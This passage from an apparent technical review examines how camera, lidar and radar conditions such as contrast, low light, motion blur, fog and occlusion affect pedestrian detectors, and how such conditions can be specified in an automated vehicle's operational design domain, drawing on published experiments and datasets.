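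Weber contrast suits one object against a fairly plain background, which makes it an object-level descriptor. Michelson contrast suits stripes and other repeating patterns. Root-mean-square contrast works for any patch of pixels and is the natural choice for a whole frame. (Some programs leave out the division by the mean.)

The choice of contrast measure can change which pedestrian seems harder to see. Against a road with a luminance of 10, a dark coat at 5 has a Weber contrast of −0.5 and a pale coat at 20 has one of +1, but both have a Michelson contrast of 0.33. A checked jacket, half at 5 and half at 15, has an average luminance of 10, so its Weber contrast with the road is zero. Its root-mean-square contrast is 0.5, and most people would see it easily.

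Connected Places (2020), a set of sensor definitions from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, defines camera contrast by the luminances of target and background, assuming that the same source lights both. This assumption fails for a pedestrian under a street lamp in front of an unlit hedge. The document also gives a usual detection threshold of 0.05, at which there is a 50 per cent chance of detecting a large black object against a bright horizon. This threshold is useful for comparing cameras but gives little information about whether a camera would detect a child in front of a hedge.

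Calculating Weber contrast from an image requires choosing which pixels belong to the target and which to the background. A box around a pedestrian also contains a lot of road and wall, and a narrow ring around the body may give a different background value from the whole frame. The calculation also uses pixel values in place of luminance. If the target has a value of 600 and the background 700 in an unprocessed image, and the camera adds 512 to every pixel even in total darkness, the contrast is −0.14 before subtracting the 512 and −0.53 after. An ODD that limits contrast therefore needs to specify the formula, the regions and how pixel values relate to luminance.

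### Light as electrons per pixel

The brightness of a finished picture is a poor measure of how much light the camera received, because the camera can brighten a dark scene electronically. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, instead count the electrons that light releases in each pixel. Their model is

y = gx + b + ε

where y is the recorded pixel value, x is the number of electrons, g is the gain (how much the value rises per electron), b is the black level, such as the 512 above, and ε is noise from reading out the sensor. Subtracting b and dividing by g gives an estimate of x. They average it over a person's box, which produces an object-level descriptor.

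Electrons matter because they determine the noise. Light arrives at random, so a pixel that collects x electrons on average varies by about √x from one exposure to the next. With readout noise of r electrons, the ratio of signal to noise is

x ÷ √(x + r²)

If r is 3, a pixel with 1,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31, and a pixel with 10 has a ratio of 2.3. Raising the gain can make both pixels equally bright, but it amplifies the noise along with the signal. Two frames with the same average brightness can therefore differ more than tenfold in signal-to-noise ratio.

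Few archives allow this calculation because it requires unprocessed sensor files and the gain and black level, either from the manufacturer or from an experiment. Pais and colleagues note that labelled datasets of unprocessed sensor files are fewer and smaller than those of ordinary images.

### Blur and fine detail

A camera that turns while its shutter is open smears the image sideways. Near the centre of the frame,

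blur length = f × turning rate × exposure time

with the turning rate in radians per second. A car that turns at 20° per second rotates at 0.35 radians per second, so with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, the smear is 7 pixels long. It is the same for near and far objects. A pedestrian who walks across the view at 1.5 m/s, 30 metres from a car that is standing still, produces a smear of only 1 pixel.

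Driving straight ahead blurs the image unevenly. At 15 m/s with the same camera, a parked car 3 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead blurs by 9 pixels, while another in the same row, 60 metres ahead, blurs by a quarter of a pixel. A single image-level figure for blur would be wrong for at least one of the two cars.

Blur length describes motion only. A dirty windscreen or a badly focused lens also removes detail, and the modulation transfer function (MTF) covers all of these. It describes what happens to the contrast of stripes of different widths:

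MTF = contrast of the stripes in the image ÷ contrast of the original stripes

A value of 1 means that the camera preserves the stripes fully, and 0 means that it turns them into plain grey. For a steady sideways smear of L pixels and upright stripes that repeat every p pixels, the value is |sin(πL/p) ÷ (πL/p)|. A 7-pixel smear leaves 90 per cent of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 28 pixels, 64 per cent at 14 pixels and none at 7 pixels. During a turn, a smear of this size can leave the broad shape of a nearby pedestrian visible but erase the gap between the legs.

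Connected Places recommends measuring the MTF with standard test charts. It warns that most resolution measures were designed for grey images and do not account for the air between camera and target. In traffic images the original pattern is unknown, so an engineer has to estimate the MTF from something that ought to be sharp, such as the edge of a road sign.

Exposure time affects both blur and the amount of light collected. Halving it shortens the 7-pixel smear to 3.5 pixels but also halves the number of electrons. If a camera lengthens its exposure after dark, its night images will tend to have both more blur and more noise, so comparing day and night images will not separate the two effects.

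### The Japanese framework

These formulas use optical and geometric quantities, but an ODD is usually written in terms of conditions such as fog, low sun or a hill. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026), now in version 4.0, describes the link between the two in more detail than any other published source. Its guidance on testing automated vehicles extensively covers perception disturbances, which are conditions that degrade what a sensor measures or what the software recognises.

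The framework first sorts the causes of disturbances by whether they lie in the vehicle and its sensors, in the surroundings, or in the object the vehicle has to recognise. It then lists the physical or computational principles by which disturbances arise. For cameras, these begin with the lens and the image sensor and continue through the stages of recognition. Large tables for each type of sensor cross the causes with the principles, and a mark means that the cause can act through that principle.

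Causes in the same column are treated as interchangeable, so a tester can choose one to represent the others. This partly offsets the growth in combinations. Instead of testing every kind of weather at every distance, a tester can use one airborne substance that reduces contrast, provided that the tested range includes conditions at least as severe as any in the ODD. The choice may also depend on which cause a laboratory can reproduce. The saving depends on whether the columns group causes correctly, because two causes that reduce contrast equally may still give a network different images, as a snowflake and a bank of fog do.

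In the detailed method, engineers describe the phenomenon, build a physical model of it, list the causes that change the model's inputs, set a range for each cause, and combine the result with a traffic manoeuvre. In the framework's terms, causal factors change principle parameters, which change phenomenon parameters. For fog, the causal factor is the droplets in the air, and the principle parameters are luminance, visibility and distance. The phenomenon parameters are contrast, fine detail, how much of the image is affected, how quickly the effect changes and how long it lasts.

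| Camera disturbance | Examples of causes | Physical model | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion and truncation | Another vehicle, dirt on the sensor, the crest of a hill | Light travels in straight lines until something blocks it | Part of the object is missing for some time |
| Loss of contrast and fine detail | Fog, rain, snow, spray | Particles weaken light from the object and add scattered light | Lower contrast, blurred outlines |
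| Saturation | Low sun, headlamps, reflections from a wet road | Luminance exceeds the range that the exposure setting allows | Bright areas turn plain white |

For each disturbance, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association selects severe cases. It places the occlusion where it hides important features, and in the contrast tests it gives the target the same colour as the background, which is black or grey for road surfaces and white for snow. In one occlusion scenario, a vehicle changes lanes and reveals a second vehicle that is more heavily hidden.

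Saturation is the clearest example of how a cause leads to its effect. In the framework's model, a pixel's value is its luminance multiplied by the exposure time, the gain and several factors fixed for the camera. The camera sets its exposure from the average luminance of part of the previous frame. Suppose a car is about to leave a dark tunnel and its camera can distinguish luminances up to 2,000. Outside, a pale van at 4,000 stands in front of a concrete wall at 3,000. The van's Weber contrast with the wall is 0.33, but both exceed the limit and turn white, so the contrast in the image is zero. The camera corrects its exposure in the next frame, though very strong or sudden light can still leave white areas.

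The derivation is weakest for fine detail. The association gives an equation for the loss of contrast in fog, but reports that it found no equation for how fog, rain or snow affects spatial frequency, only descriptions in words. It therefore reuses the contrast parameters. The contrast equation reduces all luminance differences at a given distance by the same proportion, regardless of the size of the detail. A simulator that applies only this equation produces pale pedestrians with sharp outlines, whereas the framework describes real fog as also blurring outlines.

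### A worked example in fog

In daytime fog, part of the light from an object never reaches the camera, and droplets along the way scatter other light towards it. The framework uses an equation known as the Koschmieder model:

L = L₀ × exp(−σd) + L_f × (1 − exp(−σd))

Here L₀ is the luminance of the object in clear air, L_f is the luminance of the fog, d is the distance and σ describes how quickly the fog weakens light. If the object appears against the fog itself, subtracting L_f from both sides and dividing by it shows that the Weber contrast shrinks by a factor of

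C = exp(−σd)

C is the fraction of the original contrast that remains, although the framework's term for it is "contrast". This fraction equals the contrast in magnitude only for a completely black object.

σ can be calculated from the visibility V, which meteorologists usually define as the distance at which 5 per cent of the light in a beam remains, so σ = 2.996 ÷ V. The results below use this formula, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall.

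| Visibility | Distance | Contrast remaining | Height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10 m | 74% | 170 pixels |
| 100 m | 30 m | 41% | 57 pixels |
| 100 m | 60 m | 17% | 28 pixels |
| 200 m | 30 m | 64% | 57 pixels |
| 200 m | 60 m | 41% | 28 pixels |

The label "fog" applies to all five rows, and even "fog with 100 m visibility" covers retained contrast from 74 to 17 per cent. Contrast alone is not enough either, because the pedestrian retains 41 per cent both at 30 metres in the thicker fog and at 60 metres in the thinner fog, but is twice as tall in the image at 30 metres. Height alone is also not enough, since a pedestrian 28 pixels tall may retain 17 or 41 per cent of the contrast.

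If the car turns as in the blur example, the pedestrian is smeared by 7 pixels in both of the 41 per cent cases. At the average proportions in the Caltech data, the pedestrian is about 23 pixels wide in the first case and 12 in the second, so the smear covers 30 per cent of the first pedestrian's width and 60 per cent of the second's. The second pedestrian therefore loses much more of their shape, even though the contrast and the blur in pixels are the same.

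These figures depend on the threshold used to define visibility. Some sources use 2 per cent instead of 5, which changes the constant from 2.996 to 3.912. With the 2 per cent threshold, visibility of 100 metres leaves 31 per cent of the contrast at 30 metres. An ODD that limits visibility should state which definition it uses.

Contrast also depends on the background. Suppose the pedestrian has a luminance of 25 and stands directly in front of a wall at 50, in fog at 100. In clear air the contrast with the wall is −0.5. In the 41 per cent case it falls to −0.13, about a quarter of the original, because the fog also brightens the wall. At night the fog is not evenly bright, so it has no single luminance to use as L_f. Each lamp produces a glow that fades outwards, and the contrast depends on where the lamps are.

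Fog and spray can also be local. The framework distinguishes disturbances that fill the view from those around the target or along the lane. A uniform fog should change an image-level measure of contrast, but spray from a lorry that hides one motorcyclist may hardly change it.

### Why physics does not set the limit

An engineer can use the equations to calculate that a pedestrian will be 28 pixels tall with 41 per cent of the original contrast, but not whether a particular network will detect that pedestrian. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association acknowledges that there is no single definitive method by which cameras extract features, and it uses classical image-processing methods as examples. It derives its ranges from the ODD, physical constraints and the sensor's characteristics, and does not give a value at which recognition fails.

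Such a value also depends on training. A network trained on thousands of small pedestrians in fog may recognise them at a contrast too low for another network with the same camera. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) tested seven detectors on the same set of partly hidden people. One began to fail badly at 30 per cent occlusion, while others kept working up to 60 per cent.

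A few limits remain no matter how much a detector is trained. If two surfaces have both turned white in the frame, their original difference is lost, and a pedestrian completely hidden by a van sends no direct light to the camera. These cases can be identified confidently from physics. Most cases that matter for an ODD are much less extreme, so finding the detector's limits requires experiments on the detector itself.

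### Lidar and radar

Lidar and radar emit their own signals and measure distance directly, so some of the descriptors used for cameras matter less for them. Darkness does not weaken a laser pulse, but bright sunlight can saturate the lidar receiver or hide a faint return in noise. For lidar, the visible colour of a coat matters less than how well the fabric reflects the laser's wavelength.

For lidar, the nearest equivalent of pixel height is the number of points on an object. If a lidar sends out a beam every 0.1° horizontally and vertically, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall receives about 310 beams at 30 metres and 77 at 60. The returns also weaken with distance. In the framework's lidar equation, the received power is proportional to the object's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance, with a further loss in rain. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and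 again on the way back. If it weakens the laser as much as visible light, then in the case where a camera keeps 41 per cent of the contrast, the lidar keeps only 17 per cent of its signal.

Rain can also create false lidar points. Light reflected by drops close to the sensor travels a much shorter path, and if this return is stronger than the pedestrian's, the lidar records points where there is no object. The number of false points is an image-level descriptor with no counterpart in a camera image.

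Fog affects radar less, and the framework rates even dense fog as a small effect. Distance has a larger effect because the received power falls with its fourth power, so a pedestrian at 60 metres returns a sixteenth of the power of the same pedestrian at 30. Radar cross-section, which depends on an object's size, shape, material and orientation, replaces visual appearance as a descriptor. Connected Places gives a cross-section of 1 square metre for a person. A lorry with a cross-section of 100 square metres at the same distance would return a hundred times as much power and could mask a pedestrian beside it. The useful descriptor is therefore the strength of the pedestrian's return relative to those of neighbouring objects, which is similar to contrast but does not depend on light.

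Radar waves reach a target both directly and by bouncing off the road, and the two sets of waves can cancel each other at particular distances. The signal can then be weaker at one distance than at a slightly greater one, so a single maximum range does not describe where the radar works. Each sensor also needs its own occlusion ratio for the same object, because a lidar on the roof may detect a child over a parked car's bonnet when the camera behind the windscreen cannot.

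## Experiments that vary one descriptor at a time

To find out how much blur a detector tolerates, an engineer can take a photograph in which it detects a pedestrian, make copies with increasing blur, and run the detector on each. The street, the light, and the pedestrian's size and clothing are the same in every copy, so if the detector misses the pedestrian when the blur reaches 9 pixels, the blur caused the miss. Repeating this with several hundred pedestrians gives a curve of miss rate against blur length, from which the engineer can read a blur limit.

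Ordinary recordings rarely show the effect of a single condition directly because conditions change together, as blur and noise often do at night. Experimenters can separate the effects by changing only one property of a photograph. They can also render artificial scenes in which a program chooses every property independently at random, so that small pedestrians are no more likely than large ones to be in the dark.

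### Darkening photographs

Pais and colleagues, who measure light in electrons per pixel, tested one detector on both real and artificially darkened images. Their photographs come from AODRaw, a collection of unprocessed Sony camera images that includes traffic scenes, rain, fog and darkness. The test photographs, cut into smaller pieces for the detector, contain 9,650 people. They scored the detector by mean AP, which here means AP averaged over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

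On the real photographs, light seemed to make almost no difference. Pais and colleagues divided the people into ten brightness bands, each with about 500 correct detections. Mean AP stayed between 0.28 and 0.35, and the darkest band, from 3 to 34 electrons, scored slightly higher than the brightest.

They attribute this to a shortage of dark examples, reporting that fewer than 100 people average under 100 electrons per pixel. That count conflicts with their results, because the three darkest bands, all below 96 electrons, together contain about 1,500 correct detections.

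For the controlled test, they selected the 500 most brightly lit people and made darker copies of each at a series of light levels. Their program converted pixel values into electrons, reduced the number of electrons, simulated the sensor's random variation at that level, and converted the result back into pixel values. Light had a large effect in this test, with mean AP falling from about 0.30 at 1,000 electrons to 0.10 or less around 10 electrons. Below 3.5 electrons, the detector found nobody with the required 50 per cent confidence.

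These figures apply only if the camera's gain is fixed. Suppose a sensor records 512 in total darkness and one extra unit for each electron. A person at 1,000 electrons has an average pixel value of 1,512, and the same person at 10 electrons has 522, which is almost black. A camera on automatic settings would raise its gain and make the person bright again, though with more noise. Pais and colleagues repeated the test with the gain raised to compensate for the lost light.

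| Electrons per pixel | Mean AP, gain unchanged | Mean AP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

At 11 electrons, raising the gain removes about three quarters of the loss, so most of the collapse came from the image being nearly black and much less from noise. This also offers a simpler explanation for the flat result on real photographs. If the camera had raised its gain in the dark, the detector should have lost only a few hundredths of mean AP at 33 electrons, and differences in people's size or pose could easily hide a loss that small. A limit of 10 electrons per pixel would mean little unless the ODD also specified how the camera sets its gain.

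Pais and colleagues also tested whether the detector performs similarly on darkened images and real dark ones. They paired 500 people in normal light with 500 in real low light, each pair having bounding boxes of nearly the same area, then darkened each normal-light image to match the light and gain of its partner. They did this three times with different people. Mean AP was 0.31 on the darkened images and 0.30 on the real ones, with a spread between runs of 0.01 to 0.02. A cruder method, which dimmed the pixels without adjusting the noise, gave 0.33.

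The agreement is good, but it supports only the right-hand column of the table, because the darkened images in this check had their gain adjusted. When the test required an overlap of 0.8, the darkened images scored slightly higher than the real dark images, at 0.18 against 0.15. Pais and colleagues suggest that annotators may have drawn less accurate boxes in real darkness, while the darkened copies kept their daytime boxes.

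### Hiding part of a pedestrian

Occlusion is harder to vary on its own, because the experimenter has to put something in front of the person. To compare seven detectors, Gilroy and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 724 images containing 820 people, with occlusion from 0 to 99 per cent. Some people stood behind real obstacles, and others had obstacles pasted over them. Mean AP over the whole set ranged from 0.361 for RetinaNet to 0.533 for CenterNet. In general, the share of people detected dropped markedly once more than half the body was hidden.

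Of the seven detectors, those that handled occlusion best also raised far more false alarms. SSD and SSDlite, two related detectors, still found most people at 60 per cent occlusion, but raised roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN. For one partly hidden pedestrian, SSD drew 84 boxes, only one of which was correct. Developers who set an occlusion limit should therefore also specify how many false alarms they accept, since a detector can appear to tolerate occlusion by drawing many boxes.

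This benchmark doesn't hold the scene fixed. The people at 20 per cent occlusion are mostly different from those at 70 per cent, and they may also differ in size, pose or background. Some bands contain as few as 55 people. If a detector finds half of them, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the turning points at 30, 50 and 60 per cent are approximate. The general decline is much more reliable, because all seven detectors showed it. Newer detectors have the same weakness. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detectors, including the recent YOLOv12, on street images and reported that occlusion consistently raised miss rates.

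An earlier study shows how occlusion and distance together affect detection. In *Synscapes*, Wrenninge and Unger (2018) rendered 25,000 street scenes, each with its own layout, and independently varied properties such as the sun's height, the number of cars and the camera's speed. They took a detector trained on the real KITTI images, ran it on 20,000 of the scenes, and sorted the results by distance and occlusion.

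A person 80 per cent hidden at 10 metres was as hard to detect as a fully visible person more than 50 metres away. A person's image is 25 times larger in area at 10 metres than at 50, so even with only a fifth of the body visible, the near person showed at least five times as many pixels as the far one. A developer who merged size and occlusion into one descriptor, "visible pixels", would expect the near person to be much easier to detect.

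Occlusion had a strong effect up to about 40 metres. Beyond that, the detector found partly hidden people as often as fully visible ones, probably because it was doing badly with everyone. A researcher who varied occlusion only at 60 metres could therefore conclude that it hardly matters, even though the same test at 10 metres would show a large effect.

*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026), a study from research on robots that pick up objects, tests occlusion more strictly. The camera stayed still while clutter hid more and more of a target object. The study tested three current models that find objects from a written description: Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and SAM 3. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of the models' confident detections landed on the target.

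The confidence scores reflected this to different degrees. Their correlation with the visible share of the object was 0.45 for OWLv2, 0.25 for SAM 3 and zero for Grounding DINO, whose confidence stayed high even when it marked the wrong place. These numbers describe scenes such as a can on a crowded table, so they do not carry over to driving scenes such as a pedestrian behind a van. But the result gives engineers a reason to measure occlusion separately instead of relying on a detector's confidence to reveal it.

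### Blur and noise in current detectors

Most recent experiments on blur, noise and contrast use COCO, a general image dataset, and apply each kind of damage at five levels of severity. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the mean AP of four current detectors, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, fell steadily as severity rose. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance images, the detector RTMDet's mean AP under level 5 motion blur was about a third of its mean AP at level 1.

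A severity level of 5 has no unit, so it does not help anyone write an ODD. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) collected 59 kinds of image damage from three sources and applied each at five levels to 5,000 COCO images. It measured how far the damaged images differed from the originals.

Two of the sources include an effect called "Gaussian blur". At level 1, one source's version visibly blurs the image and the other's leaves it unchanged. At level 3, a typical pixel is wrong by about 18 grey levels out of 255 in the first version and 11 in the second. The levels are uneven even within one source, where level 3 of a colour-saturation effect changes the image less than level 2 does.

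Replacing levels with a measured difference only partly solves this. The first version of level-3 blur is stronger by average pixel error, but the second is stronger by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness. Becker and colleagues therefore present their measurements as descriptions of the damage, not predictions of how much a detector's performance will drop. For motion blur, a physical quantity such as the length of the smear in pixels would be more useful in an ODD than either measure, because an engineer can calculate it in advance.

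The shape of the blur also matters. In *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) criticise common benchmarks for imitating a badly focused lens too simply and leaving out the various shapes into which real lenses spread a point of light. A detector that works with an even, round blur may still fail with a lens that stretches each point to one side.

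Scoring can also mislead. One common effect warps the image elastically but leaves the annotators' boxes where they were. Becker and colleagues point out that part of the measured loss then comes from boxes that no longer fit their objects.

A limit found by varying one descriptor may apply to only one combination of detector and data. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) compares models trained on COCO with models trained on pictures of tools. Brightness changes were among the most harmful distortions for the tool models and among the least harmful for the COCO models. But blur harmed the tool models less, apparently because a blurred tool keeps its overall shape and colour.

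Other software in the vehicle can also change the blur limit. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), the detector YOLOv8 scored 50.8 out of 100 on images with motion blur. It scored 80.1 when a separate network restored the images first, and a version trained to restore and detect together scored 82.3. A blur limit in an ODD would therefore have to apply to the whole chain from lens to detector, and the developer would have to measure it again after changing any part.

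### Limits based on human sight

Developers can measure limits of this kind only once they have a finished detector. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed a way to set requirements beforehand. They measured how much an image can change before people start to make mistakes, and required a network to tolerate the same amount of change.

They started from 50 image transformations in two public software libraries. Using a checklist of hazards in computer vision, they kept 45 that could represent a danger in practice, then removed those that cannot vary smoothly and those that duplicate the same hazard. Eight remained. To compare them on one scale, Hu and colleagues defined visual change as

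visual change = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original picture remains in the altered one. Visual change is 0 if people cannot notice the difference or if the altered picture looks better than the original, and 1 if no information remains.

About 2,000 people recruited online saw each picture for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and had five people judge each picture. They set one limit where people's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount and another where their answers began to differ from those for the originals.

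| Transformation | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Artificial frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random change of colours | 0.48 | 0.48 |

By this formula, people tolerated blur that destroyed 98 per cent of the visual information, but they began to make mistakes when a change of colours had destroyed only 48 per cent. Visual change therefore cannot be a consistent measure of difficulty. The formula does not account for what the viewer is trying to recognise, and a car is still recognisable when heavily blurred.

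To pass, a network must be at least as accurate on pictures altered within the limit as on the originals, with 95 per cent confidence. None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements, but even a network that lost no accuracy could fail. With random noise, ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy. The test added 1.0 point to that loss for uncertainty and required the total to be zero or less. Some losses were larger, up to 8 points for one network when contrast was altered in the low-resolution pictures of another dataset, CIFAR-10. A more useful test would allow a stated loss, such as 1 point, and use enough pictures to measure it.

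The human limits also depend on the experiment. The rule requires a statistically significant fall in accuracy, so an experiment with fewer participants would tend to give a higher limit. Hu and colleagues add that the limits apply only to the kind of pictures tested. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras.

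### Human sight as a yardstick for networks

There are good reasons to compare a driving system with people. Road signs, street lamps and reflective clothing suit human eyes, and the public will reasonably object if an automated car hits somebody whom any human driver would have seen. A limit based on human tests also stays the same when engineers retrain the network, so a regulator or customer could set it in advance.

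Human sight is a much less reliable predictor of where networks fail. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 14 kinds of image damage, 16 categories of object and 7,718 participants. No network matched human accuracy over the full range of damage, and the gap was widest for blur. But the three best networks were more accurate than people under very heavy random noise (visual change above 0.85). An ODD based on human limits could therefore admit blur that a network cannot handle and exclude noise that it can handle.

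Networks can also perform differently on images that are equally hard for people. Four kinds of noise had the same effect on people, within the accuracy of the experiment. Most of the networks did better with one of them, uniform noise, than with Gaussian noise of the same visual strength. A safety engineer who tested only one of the four because they affect people equally might miss a weakness in the network.

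Training also changes the network's limit. Shen and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 briefly on about 12,000 images, and its average accuracy over all levels of "glass blur", which imitates a view through frosted glass, rose from 47 to 65 per cent. A single limit based on human sight therefore could not have described the network both before and after retraining.

The task in these experiments also differs greatly from driving. Participants and networks had to name the object in a picture, whereas a car's detector has to find a pedestrian who may occupy a thousandth of the frame. The participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, while a driver can watch a dark shape at the roadside for several seconds and notice that it moves. Human performance is a reasonable minimum standard for a network, but a system that only matched it might not be safe enough, because drivers also fail to see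 pedestrians at night.

Another drawback of visual change for ODDs is that calculating it requires the undamaged original, which exists for an edited photograph but not for a frame that a car records in real fog. Weber contrast and estimated blur length can be calculated without the original.

### Realism

All these results assume that an edited or rendered image affects a detector in the same way as a real one. For rendered scenes this is often untrue. Wrenninge and Unger's detector had an AP of 0.847 for pedestrians in real KITTI images and only 0.438 in their own renderings. In images from a computer game it managed 0.096. When such a detector misses a rendered pedestrian, the cause may be the occlusion or the rendering. (Some of the gap has nothing to do with rendering, since Wrenninge and Unger modelled their scenes on a different driving dataset.)

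The mismatch between simulated and real images persists despite better simulators. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) compares versions of the detector YOLO26 on real pictures from roadside cameras. The average overlap between predicted and real boxes was 0.799 after training on COCO photographs but 0.538 after training on images from the CARLA simulator. Adding 500 real roadside pictures to the simulated ones raised it to 0.888. Wrenninge and Unger also found a mismatch when they trained on real images and tested on simulated ones.

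Comparisons within a set of rendered images are more credible than the absolute scores. If rendering makes every pedestrian somewhat harder to detect, the detector may still do worse with hidden pedestrians than with visible ones, and for the same reason as on a real street. But the distance or occlusion level at which it begins to fail would probably understate what it can handle on a real street, so an engineer should not copy that threshold into an ODD.

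Edited photographs are usually closer to reality, but an edit can leave out other features of the real condition. A digitally darkened daytime street keeps its daytime shadows and has no headlamp glare. Pais and colleagues found agreement between darkened and real images, which suggests that these differences mattered little on average for their detector. Pasted obstacles may be less convincing, because a sharp artificial edge could itself cause detection errors or make the obstacle easier to detect.

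Image generators can now add new objects to pictures of real streets. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used this method to add random objects at random places on the road, producing 2,000 pictures of each selected street, and mapped where detectors found or missed them. Because the objects varied along with their positions, the map is reliable only where many objects were placed. Few were placed near its edges, and the share found there was often exactly 0 or 1.

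### Combinations and frequency

Changing one descriptor at a time does not show how their effects combine. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of pedestrians in clear images, 80 per cent in blurred ones and 80 per cent in dark ones. If the effects are independent, it will find about 71 per cent in images that are both blurred and dark. But it might find only 30 per cent, because blur removes the fine detail and noise from the low light hides the rest. The separate tests would give the same results in both cases.

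Testing the combinations on edited images takes fairly little computing time. Five levels each of blur, light, contrast and occlusion make 625 versions of every photograph. For 500 pedestrians that is 312,500 images, which a detector running at 50 images a second would process in under two hours.

The program must apply the changes in the right order, though. Becker and colleagues, whose main experiments use single kinds of damage, note that changing the order can substantially change the image. In a camera, motion blurs the light before the sensor adds readout noise. A program that adds the noise first and then blurs the picture will smooth away much of the noise, so the detector gets an easier image than a real camera would produce. Some quantities also need to change together. For example, when the exposure time changes, so should the blur length and the number of electrons.

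Even a complete set of combinations does not give the miss rate on the road, because the experimenter chose how many images to make at each level. If a 7-pixel blur raises the miss rate by 40 percentage points, it adds 4 points to the overall miss rate when it affects one pedestrian in ten, but only 0.04 points when it affects one in a thousand. The share of pedestrians blurred that much depends on the roads, the traffic and the camera, so engineers have to estimate it from recordings of real driving.

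## What labelled driving data show about missed objects

Recordings of real driving show how common each condition is and can reveal a detector's real errors. Researchers run the detector on labelled images and build a table with one row for each labelled object. Each row gives the object's descriptors, the scene-level attributes of the drive, and whether the detector found the object. Researchers can then compare slices, which are subsets of the data with shared attribute values, such as occluded pedestrians at night.

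Some columns of this table are easy to fill in, because the labels include size and often distance, and a short program can measure brightness. Clothing colour takes more work, because a person or another model has to label it for each object.

Nobody has edited or rendered these images, so realism is not a concern. The difficulty is that nobody has controlled the conditions either.

### Recall by scene, image and object

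Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, built such a table from nuScenes, a dataset of 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. The table lists 22 attributes for 126,000 road users within 50 metres of the car. They fine-tuned three detectors on other nuScenes scenes, then grouped the road users by one attribute at a time. For each attribute, they calculated the gap in recall between the best and worst groups, leaving out groups of 100 objects or fewer.

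| Level | Attribute | SSD | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Rain or dry | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Scene | Night or day | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Scene | Location (four districts) | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Image | Number of objects in the image | 30 | 26 | 14 |
| Object | Distance | 29 | 30 | 37 |
| Object | Occlusion class | 38 | 48 | 41 |
| Object | Share cut off by the frame | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| Object | Area of the box in pixels | 84 | 89 | 88 |

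The detectors found no objects with boxes smaller than about 200 to 400 square pixels. They found almost 90 per cent of objects with large boxes, but recall fell for objects that filled the frame. Recall was about 20 percentage points lower for road users seen from the side than for those facing the camera or facing away.

The gaps exaggerate the advantage of object-level descriptors, because an attribute with many groups has more chances of having an extreme one. "Night or day" has only two groups, each averaged over thousands of objects, while box area has many, including boxes so tiny that no detector could find the objects in them. If nuScenes recorded street lighting in lux, the gap for light might well be wider than 15 points. But finer groups alone seem unlikely to explain why the gap is 11 points for night and 41 for occlusion, which has only four classes.

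A detector may also do badly at an unusual value of a descriptor simply because it saw few such examples in training. To try to rule this out, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, accepted a factor as limiting only if recall changed with it regardless of how often each value occurred in the training data. They examined 21 factors with six detectors on synthetic images, and repeated the work with five of them on CityPersons.

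Nine factors passed: occlusion, distance, height in pixels, crowdedness, three measures of edge strength, fog, and road wetness. Occlusion had the strongest effect. Fog and wetness are scene-level attributes, so this result does not support dropping such attributes from an ODD. However, the group could measure fog intensity only in its synthetic images.

More surprisingly, brightness, contrast and contrast with the background all failed. The last may have failed because of its formula. Bayzidi and colleagues calculated the difference between the spread of grey levels within the pedestrian's box and the spread in the surroundings. A plain black coat in front of a plain white wall has no spread in either region, so its "contrast to background" is zero, although its Weber contrast is almost as strong as a dark object can have. Another of their factors, boundary edge strength, passed. It measures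 how sharply brightness changes along the pedestrian's outline, and would be high for the black coat.

Passing the test was partly a matter of judgement, however. Boundary edge strength had a low correlation with recall, but Bayzidi and colleagues accepted it after looking at the shape of the curve. They also advise against discarding the rejected factors until someone has repeated the test with more balanced training data.

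### Confounding

All these comparisons examine one factor at a time, which can mislead because factors in real traffic vary together. In a hypothetical example, a detector processes 1,000 pedestrians by day and 1,000 by night.

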